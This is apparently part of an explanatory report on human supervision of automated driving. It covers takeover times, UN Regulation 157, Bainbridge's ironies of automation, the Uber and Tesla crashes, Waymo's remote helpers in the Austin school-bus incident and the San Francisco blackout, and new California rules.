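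A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Of the 800 apparently safe cases in the earlier example, 20 were unfamiliar. If a detector catches 18 of them, each catch replaces an average cost of 40 with a referral cost of 7, saving 33, or 594 in total. Each false alarm sends a safe case to review and wastes 6. The detector therefore saves more than it wastes as long as it raises fewer than 99 false alarms among the 780 familiar cases, a rate of just under 13%. If unfamiliar cases were ten times rarer, the limit would fall to a little over 1%. These figures assume that the reviewer still errs on only 2% of unfamiliar cases, which is optimistic. If she erred on 35% of them, a referral would cost as much as leaving the case with the system, and the detector would save nothing.

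When such a tool can't detect a change, like the vaccine's effect on the risk of death, random checks can at least reveal that something is wrong. Suppose staff review one in 20 of the cases that the system keeps at a reported 1% chance of error. Out of 8,000 such cases, they would review 400 and expect to find four errors. With the hidden unfamiliar cases from the example, they would find about eight. A true rate of 1% would still produce eight or more errors by chance about one time in 20, so staff might need several rounds of checks before they could be confident that the threshold was wrong.

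## Handing control back to a driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into six levels. The easiest way to tell them apart is by whether the driver or the car must detect problems. At Levels 0 to 2, the driver has to supervise constantly, as Popular Science's *This new Mercedes self-driving system* explains, even while the car steers and controls its own speed. From Level 3 upwards, the car must detect problems, and the person behind the wheel isn't driving while the system is on.

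| Level | What the system does | Who must notice trouble | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Car | Driver, after a takeover request |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | Car | Car |

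Level 3 is the only level at which the car has to detect a problem and a person has to handle it. It therefore depends on the takeover request, the car's signal that the driver must resume driving. A Level 2 car may give no signal at all, because the driver is supposed to notice the problem herself. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without a driver, as driverless taxis do.

A system at a lower SAE level can handle more driving situations than one at a higher level. Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, worked only on approved motorways under set conditions. The company's newer Level 2 system changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights in cities, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Carmakers call such systems "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", which are marketing terms,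 not SAE levels.

### From the alert to the first action

Suppose a driver is reading on her phone at 120 km/h when her Level 3 car detects that the lane markings ahead have disappeared. The car sounds an alert. She looks up at the road, puts the phone down, and puts her hands on the wheel and her feet on the pedals. She has to work out where the lanes go, how fast the traffic is moving and whether there is a car beside her. Then she has to decide whether to brake, steer or carry on, and act on that decision.

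These steps can overlap, and a driver's hands may well reach the wheel before she understands the scene. Most researchers measure takeover time, which runs from the request (or from the appearance of the hazard, if there is no request) to the driver's first input. One common definition of an input is turning the wheel 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can meet this definition by braking in alarm at something she hasn't identified.

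*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because some experiments gave people much more time than others. In one, drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. In another, drivers got a 60-second countdown before automated driving ended, and they took nearly 20 seconds. A long takeover time therefore doesn't necessarily mean the driver was slow, since she may have used the time to check her mirrors and adjust her seat.

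Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of what causes a delay:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Having a long time available instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Doing a hands-free visual task instead of none | +0.29 s |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 s |
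| Having closed eyes instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Getting a sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The last two rows are each based on five or fewer studies. Holding a device has a large effect because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing the alert. Age made no consistent difference.

The effect of practice matters most for unfamiliar situations. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the measured takeovers were not their first. Someone who drives a reliable car on real roads may go months without being asked to take over, so she would probably do worse than the averages suggest.

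They are also averages, but crashes depend on the slowest responses. People who didn't react at all had no takeover time to record, so the averages leave them out. If a fleet issued 50,000 requests a day and one in 1,000 got no response within ten seconds, 50 cars a day would need some other way to stop. Nearly all the studies used simulators (only five used a real car), and people who know they can't be hurt may be in less of a hurry. Zhang and colleagues caution against using their results to decide how much warning is safe.

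### The time it takes to drive well

How quickly a driver touches the controls is a poor measure of how quickly they regain control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tracked drivers' steering and eye movements in a simulator after the automation switched off. Drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane, more than ten times the average takeover time, although the two figures come from different experiments. Steering was steadier when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because drivers had been looking away from the road.

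A fast takeover can be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. They also summarise an earlier review of eleven studies, which found that drivers with more time took over later and more skilfully. According to that review, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, concluded that 10 seconds seemed adequate, depending on the driver's state and the traffic.

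### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for Level 3 motorway driving. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

Once the car has asked the driver to take over, it must keep driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill with its hazard lights on. Except after a severe failure, it may not start this manoeuvre until 10 seconds after the request. The car stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes by itself, or its current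 motorway lane if it can't.

At 120 km/h, a car covers about 133 metres in 4 seconds and 333 metres in 10. The regulation says the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared during the stop, so stopping from that speed takes at least another

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{33.3^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 139 \text{ metres}.$$

A car that doesn't slow down while it waits therefore needs about 470 metres to stop after issuing the request. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before it gets there. For roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, however close that is.

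The car must therefore drive safely for ten seconds or more in the same conditions that triggered the takeover request. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy*, a trade press article, cites the difficulty of guaranteeing this as a reason for doubts about Level 3. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car itself to brake or swerve rather than rely on the driver.

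The regulation also requires the car to check that a driver is present and available to take over. If the driver leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also detect at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. Under these limits, a driver who falls asleep could travel for up to 55 seconds, or about 1.8 kilometres at 120 km/h, before the car begins to stop. This is less alarming than it would be at Level 2, because the car is supposed to be driving competently all that time.

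When the car issues a takeover request, it must switch off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens. It cannot switch off a phone in the driver's hand, which lengthened takeover times more than any other distraction in the experiments.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), before any of these cars existed. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when something abnormal happens. Abnormal moments need more skill than ordinary ones, but the automation has removed the ordinary work in which people gain and keep that skill.

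One of the losses Bainbridge describes is physical skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent years only watching may have become a novice again. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the process behaves, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and learn it properly only by seeing the results of their own actions. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

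The operator also loses track of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas the driver of a Level 3 car may have ten seconds to take over.

The last loss is attention. Bainbridge relied on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and look for occasional double jumps. They missed about one double jump in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch an almost unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. This goes further than Mackworth's figures, since people still caught about three-quarters of the double jumps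 after the first half-hour. But a supervisor who misses a quarter of the dangers is a poor safeguard, and dangers on a motorway are much rarer than the double jumps on Mackworth's dial.

Her answer was an automatic alarm, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm isn't working. Level 3 has this weakness because the driver can look away and rely on the car for alerts. If the car fails to detect a hazard, the driver isn't watching for it either.

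Bainbridge also advised that, in an emergency, a machine rather than a person should shut the process down if that is simple and cheap. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, she argued, and without one the process shouldn't be built if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can usually stop, so the minimum risk manoeuvre follows her advice fairly closely. Researchers have studied loss of skill more in aviation, notably after the crash of Air France flight 447. The road crashes below mostly concern drivers' attention.

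### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

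The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path properly. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to avoid braking for false alarms, so the alert to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to take over.

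The operator had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the impact. She wouldn't have needed the alert if she had been paying attention. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators badly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one some months earlier, and managers seldom reviewed the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator. The crash fits Bainbridge's account of attention well, but it isn't evidence about lost driving skill, because the operator never had a chance to use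 hers.

### Autopilot and the Benavides verdict

Tesla's Autopilot gave ordinary car owners a similar supervisory job. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road and intervene without waiting for a request. In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed a long investigation in which it identified 467 crashes involving Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for such a permissive system.

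These figures show that many drivers weren't supervising Autopilot as they were supposed to. Determining whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it would require a comparison of similar drivers on similar roads, which these figures don't provide.

Individual crashes can also be hard to interpret. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, her family sued Tesla and the driver, who said that Autopilot had been on (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB then found that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Given that finding, the crash is weak evidence about failures of supervision.

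A crash in Key Largo, Florida, led to the most important court decision so far. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* breaks the award down into about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

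Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator while his eyes were off the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled him about what Autopilot could do. The main question was whether a carmaker should be held responsible for inattention that its own product and advertising make more likely. The jury decided that it should, in part. The verdict covers one set of facts, and an appeal is still open.

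The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in early 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. A trade association of manufacturers supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). In September the plaintiffs asked the court to keep the award, and in November Tesla again urged it to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla has been settling other cases, which avoids a jury's finding on who was at fault. One concerned a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

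### Whether monitoring and longer warnings help

Engineers can reasonably reply to Bainbridge that a driver doesn't have to stay vigilant unaided for hours, because a camera can detect that she has looked away and an alarm can bring her attention back. A car with better sensors can also warn her earlier. The takeover experiments support part of this reply. Drivers respond faster to sounds and vibrations than to a dashboard light, they are quicker if they have taken over before, and they take over better when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues expect little from new alert designs and instead recommend training drivers, banning handheld devices where a takeover request could be urgent, and building longer-range sensors.

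Monitoring works less well when it measures something other than attention. Bainbridge described plants that made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a driver can satisfy a sensor that checks for a hand on the steering wheel without watching the road.

Watching the driver's eyes is better, but a camera can only show where she is looking, not whether she understands that she must act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 crashed while looking straight at the object. The researchers had told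 them about the system's limits, but they apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Some drivers who hit the bag may have judged it harmless, so the crash rate on real roads could be lower.

Tesla's experience supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In December 2023 it recalled more than two million US cars to add stronger warnings and checks on drivers' attention. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, partly because crashes had continued. Some crashes would continue even after a good remedy, so this alone doesn't show that the changes failed.

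Longer warnings are more promising at Level 3 than at Level 2, because a Level 3 car keeps driving while the person gets ready. But they only help with problems the car can detect early. The car can ask the driver to take over a kilometre before a lane closure marked on its digital map, but it can't give that much warning of a mattress hidden behind a lorry.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Few Level 3 cars have reached the market, and the best-known ones have left it. Mercedes-Benz began offering Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. The updated S-Class and EQS came out in 2026 without Drive Pilot. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported in April that BMW was also dropping Personal Pilot from the updated 7 Series. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its AutoDrive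 programme in 2025.

The companies' stated reasons are mainly commercial. The Level 3 equipment cost German buyers €6,000 to €7,000, according to S&P Global. Jacobs reported in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Drive Pilot in the United States worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and that owners paid $2,500 a year for it on top of the cost of the hardware. BMW's head of development said demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable.

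The system was worth so little to buyers partly because of its handoffs. T3's *This level 3 autonomous driving system can do 59 mph* describes a 2024 test of the faster version around Berlin. The car handed control back when it had no car in front to follow, so a driver watching a film would have to start driving again whenever the traffic cleared. S&P Global also lists regular deactivation among the reasons the systems disappointed customers.

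Liability pushes carmakers in the same direction. S&P Global attributes the narrow limits on Level 3 partly to the manufacturer's liability while the system is active. At Level 2, the driver normally remains responsible for a system she may be poorly placed to correct. A company can therefore offer many more features with less legal risk, although the Benavides verdict suggests that Level 2 doesn't protect manufacturers completely.

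China is slowly moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models for sale (UA.News, *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*). A Changan saloon may use its system at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and an Arcfox saloon from BAIC may do so at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. The approvals are conditional, and it is unclear whether private buyers can use the systems yet. In October 2026 a ministry official said that a second round of approvals was under way (Zaobao, *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段*, 2026). The government has also published its first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026).

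Other Chinese projects are still in testing. BYD has a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Volkswagen is testing in Hefei and aims to start deliveries in the second half of 2027.

Reports differ on what Mercedes-Benz will do next. Hindustan Times' *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* reports a plan to skip Level 3 and go on to Level 4. But Auto.cz quotes the company's head of driver assistance as denying in June that it was giving up on Level 3. The company is developing a version that works at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather, but it has no release date.

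For now, the growth is in cars that people have to supervise. The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* reports that in December 2026 Tesla announced the rollout in China of an upgrade that lets cars drive through city junctions and respond to pedestrians. The driver still has to watch the road the whole time.

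## Remote helpers for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. When its software can't resolve a situation, it contacts a person elsewhere, who provides information or advice while the software keeps steering and braking, an arrangement called remote assistance. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use it, and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, describes their answers. All seven (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) rely on remote helpers.

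### From the question to the answer

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a removal van that fills its lane. The software can't determine whether the van is parked or waiting for a traffic light out of sight. The car stops and sends its camera pictures to a helper with a short question. The helper replies that the van is parked, or suggests a way round it. The software then checks the reply against what the car's sensors detect. The car pulls out if the road is clear, but it should wait if a cyclist is coming the other way, whatever the helper advised.

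Waymo runs the largest American service. Its helpers don't watch the cars continuously, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). A car starts each contact by requesting help, and its software can use or reject the advice. A separate team, based only in the United States, deals with the emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

Several companies told Markey that if no reply comes, their cars try to reach a safe stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off to the side of the road.

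It is less clear how to classify a car that has to wait for advice. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers it a proper Level 4 vehicle if it keeps moving safely or parks in the meantime. If it simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, he argues that Level 3 would be the better label, because the car would then depend on a person to get it out of trouble, as a Level 3 car depends on its driver.

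### Advice compared with remote driving

Tesla's staff can go further than Waymo's. In its letter to Markey, the company said its remote operators may take direct control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says they do this rarely, to move a car out of a bad position after every other intervention has failed. Futurism reports that the operators work in Austin and Palo Alto.

The difference matters because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and helper. A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and her braking reaches the car later still. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers about 4 metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph, so Tesla's speed limit removes much of the risk, though it doesn't give the operator a full view of what is around the car.

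The companies reported quite different delays:

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo, helpers in the US | 150 ms |
| Waymo, helpers abroad | 250 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to helper, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure given |

According to the report, this spread is a serious risk, although no research has established how much delay would make remote *assistance* dangerous. A signal takes half a second to travel to Waymo's helpers abroad and back. That adds little to the several seconds a person needs to read a question and look at the pictures, but waiting for a free helper can add much more.

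Markey also objects to Waymo's overseas staff over their knowledge of the road. About half of Waymo's helpers work abroad, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The company disclosed in February that it had staff in the Philippines. No other company in the inquiry used helpers overseas. Bot Auto, a driverless trucking firm outside the inquiry, has since announced that its remote assistants will all work in the United States and will do no driving, as Guthrie (2026) reports in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*.

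### How much help the cars need

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their helpers intervene. Tesla said the figure would reveal trade secrets. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired, as quoted by Futurism, that companies keep the numbers quiet because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

According to Waymo, in February 2026 it had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy helpers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if no helper is ever idle. The cars drove about 340 miles for each hour a helper was on duty, while a taxi driver in a city might cover 15 or 20 miles in an hour, so the helpers can't be doing most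 of the driving. But they would still have time to answer three 30-second questions on every ride.

The frequency of requests would be less informative than Cummings suggests, because overconfident cars request help less often than underconfident ones. Outsiders would also need to know what the requests are about and how often the cars would have gone wrong without an answer. At present outsiders have none of this information, and the companies have instead asked the public to accept their conclusions.

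The companies' main conclusion is that a helper's mistake can't cause much harm. All of them told Markey that their software can perform every driving task safely without assistance and would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Their claim is plausible when the car can check the advice itself, as with the cyclist beside the removal van, but much less plausible when the helper is supplying a fact that the car couldn't establish on its own.

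### A wrong answer in Austin

Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, before a remote helper was known to be involved. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating the problem in October 2025. Waymo updated its software, but the school district counted five more violations in November, as Shepardson reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it fixed the problem, and Waymo refused. In December, the company recalled 3,067 cars to update their software.

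The next known case came a month later. The NTSB describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear. An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

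Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and the car behind did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB hasn't explained the helper's answer. In his report, Markey asks whether the helper had an American driving licence and whether the pictures were out of date. Neither seems the most likely cause. The helper was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff without American licences work abroad. A delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't hide the signals of a stationary bus with its arms out. A hurried glance or an unclear picture would also explain the answer, but these are guesses.

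The incident shows the limit of the companies' assurance about bad advice. The software had stopped the car correctly, then sent the helper a factual question and accepted the reply. It had little basis for rejecting that reply, since it had sent the question because its own judgment was in doubt. In this case, the car would have done better to stay put without the helper's advice.

A designer could make the car require more evidence before acting on such a reply. Waiting for a bus takes a minute or so, while passing it can kill a child, so the evidence needed to go should be much stronger than the evidence needed to stay. The designer could require a second helper to agree. If each helper wrongly answered "No" 2% of the time and their errors were independent, both would do so in 0.04% of cases. The real gain would be smaller because both would see the same pictures.

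Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, criticizes the company more than the helper. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he objects that Waymo kept operating at school hours after two fixes had failed. He roughly estimates that its cars' record on school buses is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. He argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost her licence, and he suggests a points system that could force a company to suspend operations. His argument concerns accountability as well as competence, because the helper who typed "No" has no public role and the company has to answer for the result.

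Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. A reader commenting on Koopman's article asked whether worse conduct in a few rare situations is acceptable if far fewer people die overall. It may be, if those are the only two choices. But Waymo could have kept its cars off the roads around Austin's schools for a few hours a day and preserved nearly all of the overall benefit.

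On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the December recall had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and violations lead to citations only if they are detected. Koopman notes that the reports come mainly from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

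### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sent a helper a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

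Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for replies worsened the existing traffic jams. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

City officials gave a harsher account at a hearing in March 2026, summarised by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). They reported that more than 1,500 Waymos had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That would be about half of the company's fleet, so the figure may count some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car manually, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two themselves. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymos also blocked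 firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The surge also slowed the hotline that Waymo keeps for emergency crews. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, puts the longest wait at 53 minutes. Waymo apologised at the hearing, but its representatives declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity.

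Within days of the blackout, Smith offered three possible explanations. The wireless network might have failed, the cars might have rejected everything the helpers suggested, or the system for sorting and assigning requests might have been inadequate. Waymo's account supports the third. Smith also noticed that some Waymos were blocking others, so helpers would have had to free particular cars first, which is not easy with a system that treats each car's question as a separate job.

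### Why the queue broke down

A service can fall behind even with plenty of staff. In an invented example, a company has 70 helpers on duty and each question takes 30 seconds. One helper can answer 120 questions an hour, so all 70 can answer 8,400.

On an ordinary day, the company's 3,000 cars each send one question an hour, which keeps 25 helpers busy on average. If the cars run into difficulties independently, the number of busy helpers typically varies by about $\sqrt{25} = 5$ either way, so it will rarely exceed 40. From these figures, a manager might reasonably conclude that 70 helpers are too many.

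Then the power fails in a city where the company has 800 cars. Each car now asks a question, gets its answer 30 seconds later, drives for two and a half minutes, and has to ask again at another dark junction. At one question every three minutes, 800 cars send

$$800 \times 20 = 16{,}000 \text{ questions an hour},$$

nearly twice what the helpers can answer, even if they ignore every other city.

The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars don't send new questions. The helpers answer 140 questions a minute, and each answer lets a car drive for two and a half minutes, so about 350 cars are moving at any moment. Helpers are dealing with 70 more. The other 380 are waiting, for an average of $380/140 \approx 2.7$ minutes each. More than half the fleet in that city is standing still, much of it at junctions.

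Delay can also create more work, which is what Smith means by his warning of spiralling delays. Suppose one answer in four arrives after the gap in traffic has closed, and the car has to request help again. The helpers still give 140 answers a minute, but only 105 get a car moving. The number of cars in motion falls to about 260, and 540 stand still.

On an ordinary day, rare problems such as a mattress or a loose horse in the road occur at random across a fleet, as the earlier calculation assumed, and a shared pool of helpers copes well. But the cars share streets, a phone network and software, so a blackout, a flood or a programming error can cause the same problem for hundreds of them within minutes. A company that staffs for average demand will then have too few helpers just when the streets are most crowded with fire engines and ambulances, and when a stalled car does the most damage.

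The company could hire more staff, and in the example it would need at least 134 helpers for that city alone. It could also have its cars ask for help less often. After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If this cut the requests in the example to one per car every 15 minutes, the 800 cars would send 3,200 an hour, which 27 helpers could handle. This helps only during power cuts, and only if the cars then cross the junctions correctly. An earthquake would raise different questions, which is why the city's supervisors pressed Waymo for general emergency plans.

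### New rules and larger fleets

California rewrote its driverless car rules in April 2026. Remote drivers now need a special permit. Remote assistants need only a driving licence, although the original proposal would have required a permit for both, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and, if officials close off an emergency zone, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The DMV can now also restrict a fleet's size, area or speed, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Previously, the only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke the permit.

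Companies must also report "immobilizations". According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), these occur when a driverless car can't continue from a live traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The reports must state how long the car stood there and whether several cars stopped at once. They will provide a good deal of information about the next blackout, but they won't show how often helpers intervene, because a car that blocks a junction for three minutes and then continues on a helper's advice doesn't meet the definition.

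A state law, SB 1246, deals with capacity more directly. Early drafts set a fixed ratio of helpers to cars. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticises a version with one helper for every three cars, arguing that a ratio ignores how often the cars need help. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) describes a later version with one for every five. In the example above, that ratio would give the blacked-out city 160 helpers, which is enough. Across the whole fleet of 3,000 cars, it would put 600 people on duty, but an ordinary day would provide work for only about 25 of them. Reason's objection is therefore sound for normal operation, but a rule based on the usual rate of requests would have provided too few helpers in the blackout.

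The legislature dropped the ratio, and the law took its final form on 30 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This at least bases capacity on peak demand rather than the average. However, the requirement seems to concern connections more than people, so calls could still go unanswered if too few staff are free. A June draft went further, requiring enough staff to respond immediately to all calls, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). The final law also requires companies to tell local authorities immediately where their cars are during a fleetwide failure, and to send technicians to cars that nobody can recover remotely. It takes effect in July 2028.

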